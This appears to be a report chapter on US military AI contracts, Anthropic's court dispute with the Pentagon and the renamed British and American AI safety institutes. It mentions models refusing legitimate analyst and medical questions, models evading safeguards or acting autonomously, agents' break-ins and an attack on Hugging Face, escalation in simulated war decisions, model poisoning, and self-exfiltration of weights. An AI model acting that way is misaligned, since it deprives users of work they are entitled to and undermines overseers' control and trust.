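A low overall refusal rate is a crude target. Suppose a model declines 50 requests out of 1,000, of which 45 are legitimate and 5 ask for something illegal. A demand for minimal refusals counts all 50 as failures, while a demand for fewer mistaken refusals would count only the 45. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, but a model that never refuses would carry them out for anyone with a login, including a spy or a disgruntled employee. The clause did not separate the two kinds of refusal, and according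 to Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI*, the documents do not specify which requests the model should decline less often.

Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026) also argues that removing the model's refusals would let military commanders, rather than OpenAI's policy staff, decide what the model will not do. This transfer is not bad in itself, because commanders are accountable in ways that OpenAI's staff are not, but it removes a second check by people outside the chain of command. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, reads "minimal refusal rates" as probably meaning "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also mean only that the Pentagon was tired of unhelpful answers.

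It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause. The company says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon took it out. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI's explanation does confirm that the Pentagon asked for the clause. OpenAI could lower the military version's refusal rate even without the clause, so only a comparison of the military and public versions on the same requests could show how they differ.

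### OpenAI's limits and the published wording

OpenAI announced a separate agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic over limits on use had collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three limits and quotes part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording on surveillance in early March. Altman said the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The table lists each limit with the published wording.

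| Limit OpenAI says it kept | Published contract wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies | Information on Americans that the government picks up while watching foreigners |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent control of such weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Any weapon for which law and policy do not require it |
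| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |

The surveillance provision is the strongest of the three because it covers purchased data, the gap that worried Amodei. OpenAI also says that the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before using its services. The other two provisions mostly restate existing rules. The main Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban the weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

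OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the terms. The published text only partly supports this for weapons. The sentence about testing cites the directive with its date, January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to law and policy in general, with no date.

OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. Its models run only in data centres, under filters that it controls, and OpenAI staff with security clearances take part in the work. The company says it is not supplying models without guardrails, and it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need the model on the weapon itself. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has lost its connection, but less so for a weapon that stays connected to a data centre.

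AI that runs in a data centre can still influence decisions about targets. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, says in Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* that much of modern warfare consists of people in command centres making difficult decisions in front of monitors. AI can summarise their information and try to identify targets, while a person still gives the order. OpenAI's three limits all allow this, although an exhausted officer may approve a machine's suggestions with little thought.

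Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* concludes that the deal's wording does not meaningfully restrict surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that only Congress can. Amodei, a competitor with reasons to criticise the deal, called it "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo. These judgments may underrate the filters, which could stop some uses that the contract allows. But outsiders cannot inspect the filters, and The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets of the agreement.

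### Eight companies and the classified networks

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini model in classified settings for "all lawful use". The contract was more permissive than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

That week, hundreds of Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to reject classified work. They did not want Google's AI used in "inhumane or extremely harmful ways", and argued that because the work was secret, such harm could happen without their knowledge. Secrecy makes even good contract terms hard to enforce, since most of a company's staff could not find out about a violation. OpenAI's employees with security clearances partly address this problem, though they could not tell their colleagues or the public what they saw. The 2018 protest over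 Maven had led Google to let that contract lapse and adopt its pledge on weapons, but in 2026 the company went ahead with classified work.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced a larger set of agreements for its classified networks. Valinsky's *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* lists SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* correctly counts eight companies, because the Pentagon also named Oracle, apparently in a separate notice on the same day.

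Not all of the eight agreements were new contracts for frontier AI. OpenAI said its agreement was the deal from earlier in the year, and a Pentagon official said that some formal contracts were still to come. Oracle mainly provides cloud computing, and Reflection, a start-up, had not yet released a model. The agreements still ended the Pentagon's dependence on one supplier, as Anthropic's Claude had until recently been the only AI model on its classified networks.

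The announcement allows "lawful operational use". The Next Web interprets this as leaving the military to decide what is lawful, and predicts that the Pentagon will replace any company that sets specific limits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that guardrails were negotiable and that the companies had different views on them. A source familiar with Nvidia's deal said it required uses to respect civil liberties, constitutional rights and applicable law. In the terms known so far, the Pentagon has accepted references to existing law and, for OpenAI, company-run filters. It has resisted giving a supplier a veto over legal uses.

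Open models give a supplier even less control. According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, the Nvidia agreement centres on its Nemotron models, which the Pentagon can inspect and modify. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that openness improves safety and security, and it lets the military check a model without relying on the company's word. It also lets the military retrain the model to refuse fewer requests and use it without a company filter.

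### A Senate bill on frontier AI suppliers

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed that the Pentagon use its buying power to obtain safety information. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the defense secretary 180 days to set reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

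The companies would have to report who has access to their models' weights and training, any theft or sabotage, and any case in which a model had evaded its safeguards or taken autonomous actions nobody had asked for. They would have to confirm every 90 days that this information was still correct, report serious incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours, and report worrying model behaviour within seven days of judging it significant.

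The bill covers both misalignment and espionage, under a title about insider threats. The sponsors stress different dangers. Banks talked about adversaries stealing American technology, and Gillibrand about the Pentagon deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", which she said could have catastrophic consequences for national security. A law that addressed both dangers could attract senators who would not vote for a general AI safety bill.

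The reports would go to the Pentagon, however, with no assurance that the public or outside researchers would see them. The guidance part would be voluntary. If the $100 million threshold refers to a contract's ceiling, the 2025 agreements would qualify, but if it refers to the value in HigherGov's database, OpenAI's might not. Neither chamber had passed the bill when Vincent reported on it on 8 October 2026.

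### Catastrophic risk and the three questions

Officials described the threat as one to American military advantage. The Pentagon's spokesman cited "21st-century threats" when announcing the 2025 awards, and the 2026 agreements promised "decision superiority" over opponents. Hegseth's memorandum went furthest, describing military AI as a race and overriding the companies' own rules of use. The clause that overrode those rules was exceptional, but the Pentagon imposed it through ordinary purchasing, without asking Congress. By then the companies had loosened their policies and staff were already using the tools, so much of the change had happened through routine decisions before the memorandum.

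The contracts address catastrophic risk in one narrow provision, quoted by the AI Now Institute. It requires the companies to carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" on the dangers their next models might bring, with the stated purpose of helping the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise" and reduce the associated risks. This could cover a model that escapes control or helps someone build a biological weapon, but neither is named in the quoted text or in OpenAI's three limits. The redactions may hide more specific terms, so the public record supports only the claim that the contracts cover catastrophic risk narrowly.

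Khlaaf doubts that the companies should do this forecasting. She points to the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and wants independent assessment because she considers it a conflict of interest for the companies to judge the risks of their own products. But the companies know more about their unreleased models than anyone else, so an independent assessor would still depend on their cooperation.

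Hegseth's instruction to accept imperfect alignment is direct evidence that catastrophic-risk concerns are being displaced, because it treats speed as more important than the danger of misalignment. The instruction would have practical effects if it shortened testing. Vincent cites research in which AI models acting as military decision-makers leaned towards rapid escalation and pre-emptive strikes under time pressure. Officials want AI partly to speed up decisions in war, and the models showed this tendency when time was short.

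The companies gained the most access to the Pentagon. They exchange information with it, place cleared engineers inside its projects, and were due to join a working group with its policy and operational staff. OpenAI's safety researchers also gained access, but as employees of a supplier. The terms that are public give independent safety advocates no role, and even the redacted contracts were released only after a lawsuit. Google's employees lost the influence they had in 2018. Congress had written letters and drafted a bill, while the Pentagon set the terms of use one contract at a time.

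## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

Anthropic had more to lose than its competitors when the Pentagon began demanding "any lawful use" terms, because its Claude models were then the only AI models on the military's classified networks. Its own terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding. Anthropic refused to drop the bans. In response, the government designated the company a supply chain risk, a legal label that lets officials exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Two federal courts have since reviewed that decision and reached opposite results.

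The most detailed account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin ruled for Anthropic, but the government did not contest most of the facts she set out.

### Claude in government before the dispute

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version Anthropic built for national security work. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. Anthropic also received one of the four awards of July 2025. Until the argument over terms, the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk in Anthropic's products.

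Anthropic protects the public version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has weaker controls. Its monitoring system cannot block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Its usage policy was also looser, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The two bans remained only as contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

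The government's lawyers later emphasized a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The public version of Claude had refused to answer some of its researchers' questions, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

### The talks and the ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

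Amodei wanted the limit on surveillance because he saw a gap in existing law and worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He wanted the one on weapons because he thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The emails stayed polite while the public argument grew harsher. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January included the new contract clause under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The same month, Amodei published a long essay urging democracies to set firm limits on their own use of AI. Press reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

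Distrust grew after an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the court press articles identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael saw the question as a challenge to a use that the contract clearly allowed. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or its morality. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

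Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he might designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second implied that the country needed it.

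Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted.

### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out. About an hour later, in his own post, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred those companies from using Claude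 even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

Agencies complied within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended access to Claude, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons sent the company stop-work orders.

The formal reasons came afterwards. On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum calling Anthropic a "hostile party", and on 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation. Anthropic received its letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

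More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. The company estimated that the orders would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood. On 9 March it sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two separate laws.

### The case for the government

The government mainly argues, as officials already had in defending "any lawful use", that elected leaders rather than a supplier should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander under attack could reasonably find the arrangement absurd.

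Officials also feared that Claude would refuse at a critical moment. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists refusals that came up in the appeal, involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. Intelligence analysts do this work routinely, and a model trained to avoid violent content could plausibly refuse it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

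One objection is that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without labeling Anthropic a danger. The government answers that Claude also reached the military inside other contractors' products, which simply not buying from Anthropic would not have stopped. The problem is real, but Lin noted that Michael's memorandum never mentioned it and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with firms the government has barred.

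The government's account of the danger also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government's lawyers then said the real concern was a future version, which Anthropic might secretly "poison" before delivery. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same.

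### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic argues that its bans are narrow and that it never tried to interfere in a particular operation. It presents the ban on autonomous weapons as a judgment about its own product, like an aircraft manufacturer's statement of how much load a wing can bear. Claude's developers know more than the Pentagon about how it fails, and the military loses as much as anyone if a weapon picks the wrong target.

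The surveillance ban is harder to defend on those grounds. Amodei worried about Claude's errors, but he also thought the law had fallen behind the technology, and he wanted a contract to set limits that Congress had not. His opponents can fairly say that filling gaps in the law is the job of legislators. Someone would also have to decide when analyzing Americans' data becomes "mass" surveillance, and a supplier and an intelligence agency would often disagree about that.

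Anthropic can win its case without winning the argument about surveillance, because it accepts that the Pentagon may choose another supplier and objects instead that the government tried to ruin its business with everyone else. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said at the May hearing that the Pentagon could simply decline to buy a model that failed to meet its needs.

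People who seldom take the same side supported the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. In the California case, 38 people working in AI warned that the punishment would discourage professional debate. Technology trade groups also backed the company, though their members had their own government contracts to worry about. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal.

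### Two laws and two rulings

Congress passed the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared attacks on Pentagon computer systems through foreign-made components. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives similar powers to agencies across the government. Anthropic could challenge the use of the 2010 law before a trial judge in San Francisco, but had to challenge the use of the 2018 law in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

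| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product or the information on it |
| Ruling | Lin, 27 August: unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
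| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

Lin held that the 2010 law is about covert attacks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its terms openly and negotiated over them for months, and Lin reasoned that being stubborn in a negotiation does not make a supplier an adversary.

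She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress and the Pentagon's rules require. He had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he sent six committees identical letters that discussed none. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time.

Lin based her free speech finding on the wording and timing of the orders. Trump's and Hegseth's posts attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology and came one day after Amodei's public refusal. The government's lawyers could not defend Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin struck down that ban, the government-wide order and the designation under the 2010 law. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the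 Pentagon free to stop using Claude. She wrote, "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", which Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* also quotes.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, did not dispute Lin's reading of the 2010 law, but thought the 2018 law was broader because it covers "any person" and requires no bad motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read unclear wording in the government's favour because national security was involved. They accepted that Claude had refused questions at one agency and that a refusal in battle could lead to deaths. The Pentagon had not given Anthropic the advance notice that the 2018 law requires, but the majority considered the error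 harmless.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that the 2018 law requires the same kind of malicious intent as the 2010 law, and that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate". The word ends a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests that Congress meant something similarly hostile. In the majority's favor, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 although it already had "adversary" as a model. Both readings are defensible, and the judges' willingness to defer to the government helps explain why the majority's prevailed.

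The difference between the laws cannot explain why the courts also disagreed about free speech, since both were looking at the same events. Part of the reason is that Lin had to judge the February posts as government actions in their own right, while the appeals court reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law. The majority's explanation is also plausible, because the two sides had failed to agree on a term the Pentagon considered essential. But in the California case, the government said it would have feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have spared Anthropic from punishment. If she was right, Anthropic's refusal alone does not explain the exclusion.

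### When training counts as manipulation

The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters well beyond Anthropic because of how it treats training. In April the judges had asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. By September the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could change Claude Gov after delivery. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

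1. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person will manipulate a product in a way that denies or disrupts its use.
2. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some requests, which changes how the product works.
3. A refusal can deny the Pentagon a lawful use, perhaps during an operation.
4. The law does not ask why the supplier did this, so good intentions are no defence.

Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". He also considered manipulation in this sense a "certainty" rather than a risk, because Anthropic openly trains Claude this way.

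The second step applies to every frontier AI company. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests, such as help making nerve gas, and this training deliberately alters how the models function. A legal note published by Mondaq concludes that ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual restrictions can all count as manipulation if they risk disrupting the government's use of a product. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI on the day it banned Anthropic, even though OpenAI runs filters on its military models while they are in use and so arguably has more power over them than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

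Training a model to refuse does not automatically lead to exclusion, because a defense secretary still has to find a risk to national security and conclude that no milder measure is reasonably available. But if nearly every supplier meets the definition and courts defer to the secretary on the other findings, the secretary can largely choose whom to exclude. Anthropic objects to this "virtually unchecked power" over contractors in its petition for a rehearing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

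Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail (Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). This worry behind the ruling has a reasonable technical basis. A model trained on examples of requests to refuse also refuses similar requests that weren't among the examples, so its developers cannot list in advance everything it will decline.

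Testing can reduce that danger. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each new Claude model on prompts resembling its intended work before approving it, and an installed model does not change by itself. No test can cover every request the military might make in a war, but this is true of any company's model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models.

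The ruling also groups Anthropic's usage limits with Claude's refusals, though the two worked differently in practice. The bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons relied on the customer's promise to follow them, and Anthropic could not enforce them through Claude Gov. The refusals at the public health agency came from the training of a version built for the general public. That version's refusal to answer some medical questions is weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail soldiers in the field.

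Both sides built their case on the unpredictability of AI models, which may unexpectedly refuse a request or misidentify a target. The Pentagon saw this as a reason to drop a supplier that insisted on limits, while Anthropic saw it as a reason to keep a person in charge of the weapon.

Companies that want Pentagon business can now agree with the military on a written list of requests a model should decline, and share test results showing how often it declines others. This would address the fear of surprise refusals, but not the objection to having limits at all. Companies can also train a separate military model with few refusals, which is quicker and close to what the Pentagon had asked of OpenAI. Such a model is more dangerous if stolen, because the thief would not have to remove the refusal training first. The ruling does not require any company to build one, but it makes refusing to do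 so riskier for a company with large defense contracts.

### Removing Claude, and the appeals

The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. Henderson joined that order (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of interfering with how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude under the 2018 law, even though Lin had blocked the other orders on 26 March.

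The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began taking Claude off its systems and asked some contractors to certify that they were not using it. The note on Mondaq gives 30 September as the Pentagon's deadline for ending all work involving Anthropic. By then the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks.

The rules for contractors remain unclear. Steptoe reported on 19 October that the Pentagon had still not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The exclusion covers work done for the Pentagon, so contractors may still be able to use Claude in their other business. Steptoe thinks the Pentagon has sometimes claimed more authority than the law allows by telling contractors to keep Claude off certain systems even when they use it for other work.

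On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former national security officials backed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). They argued that the company's position strengthens the American lead in AI, which is also the government's aim in the race with China.

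The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to reconcile with a ruling that could affect any supplier whose products have built-in limits. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

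In California, the government had appealed Lin's temporary March order, and both sides asked the court there to wait for the ruling from Washington. Axios reported in August that the government was also expected to appeal her final decision. That decision still protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with contractors' commercial operations. If the full D.C. Circuit sides with Anthropic, the Pentagon will lose the only designation it can still enforce.

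### What the dispute changed

Trump and Hegseth declared that Anthropic was endangering American lives, soldiers and national security, and exceptional measures followed within hours. This is much closer to the Copenhagen School's model than the Pentagon's earlier contracts were. But the audiences disagreed. Federal agencies obeyed at once, Lin refused to accept the claim of danger, and the appeals court accepted a narrower measure. Trump and Hegseth's online orders are blocked, and the remaining exclusion rests on a little-known procurement law. Hegseth needed a public break to start removing Claude but has been able to continue through routine procurement.

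The dispute is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because it was mainly about limits on military use. In the talks, Anthropic objected because of Americans' privacy and weapons that might kill the wrong people, not because it feared that Claude would cause mass death or escape human control. The connection to catastrophic risk is indirect. The 38 AI workers feared that the punishment would silence the people who best understand the potential for "catastrophic misuse". Anthropic kept speaking, and Amodei published his proposal to slow down AI during the case, but Lin thought her temporary order had limited the damage.

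The ruling on training could matter more. The majority's definition of manipulation makes no exception for refusals, which are one of the main protections against a model helping someone build a biological weapon, although nothing suggests that the Pentagon objected to refusals of that kind. The Pentagon also took up, in a narrower form, safety advocates' worry that nobody can fully predict what a model will do. Officials mostly feared that it would refuse an order, while safety advocates are more afraid that it will do harm nobody ordered.

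Anthropic lost its place on the classified networks to its competitors, yet by April it was discussing its new Mythos model with the White House. Outside experts and employees of rival companies had no part in the negotiations and could contribute only by writing to the courts. Congress received the six identical letters. Anthropic had one advantage over Oppenheimer in 1954, because it could sue and the government had to put its reasons on the public docket.

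## The British and American AI safety institutes under new names

Well before Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed in court about how far anyone can predict what a model will do, Britain and the United States had created offices to study such questions. Each founded an AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to test advanced models for danger, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

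### What the new remits left out

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political and military leaders. In his speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers" but said Britain could not gain from AI without reducing its risks. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would also assess frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the armed forces, but would no longer look at bias or freedom of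 speech.

The institute's old remit was wider. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* describes "safety" as also covering misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society. But Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. If he is right, the institute mostly dropped subjects that were never central to its work. Kyle said the work would not change, but the same announcement gave the institute a crime team.

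Loss of control does not appear on the government's list. Ten days later, though, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and said other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from", whether or not their developers release the weights.

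Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the American change. Under President Biden, the institute had worked to understand and define AI's risks and advise on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives the new centre six tasks. It would write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American AI with that of adversaries, search adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden ways in), and coordinate its methods with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Its sixth task, unusual for a testing laboratory,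 would be to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security", yet his statement makes national security the main test of which risks count. Loss of control is not among the six tasks. The word "demonstrable" may have helped to exclude it, since it is hard to demonstrate a danger that researchers expect from systems that do not exist yet. That reason became weaker in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The department also wanted the centre to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, but researchers fear the same behaviour from misaligned models, which could also be trained in the United States.

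| Subject | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and misinformation | Bias and free speech go to other programmes | Absent, and Lutnick attacks "censorship" |
| Weapons and cyberattack | Still central, with crime alongside | Still central, as "demonstrable risks" |
| Loss of control | Absent from the announcement, present in Kyle's letter | Absent |
| Foreign models | New instruction to test models from anywhere | New focus on adversaries' models |
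| Agreements with companies | Voluntary, as before | Voluntary, and the centre becomes industry's main contact in government |
| Defence and intelligence | Closer work with the defence laboratory and the national cyber agency | Coordination with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies |

### Two meanings of "AI security"

The British institute uses "AI security" mostly to mean protecting people from what AI systems can do. Many engineers use the term for protecting the systems themselves from anyone trying to steal a model's weights, corrupt its training data or sabotage the computers it runs on.

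*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) mostly uses "security" in the engineers' sense. It draws on interviews with people in industry, government and civil society, and on an expert workshop, to rank what the field needs. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights was also in the top ten. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that would gain business from the recommendations. The paper also recommends harmonising terminology, which is evidence that people in the field misunderstand one another.

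Confusing the two meanings matters when a government claims credit for its work on AI security, because a country could guard its data centres perfectly and never learn whether the models inside would help someone make a nerve agent. The Commerce Department's six tasks require the centre both to improve the security of AI systems and to find out how dangerous those systems are to others.

The meanings overlap when a model copies its own weights to an outside computer, because this is both a theft and an escape from control. Gekker and colleagues recommend studying proofs that would rule out specific unaligned actions, and "AI self-attacks", in which a system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. An official with no interest in misalignment might still fund this research. But it would only help to contain a misaligned system, which would still not intend to follow the instructions people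 gave it.

### Britain's tests and its warning about control

The British institute had about 100 staff in May 2026, some from intelligence agencies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its interim director earlier that year was Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the *AI Security Institute* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

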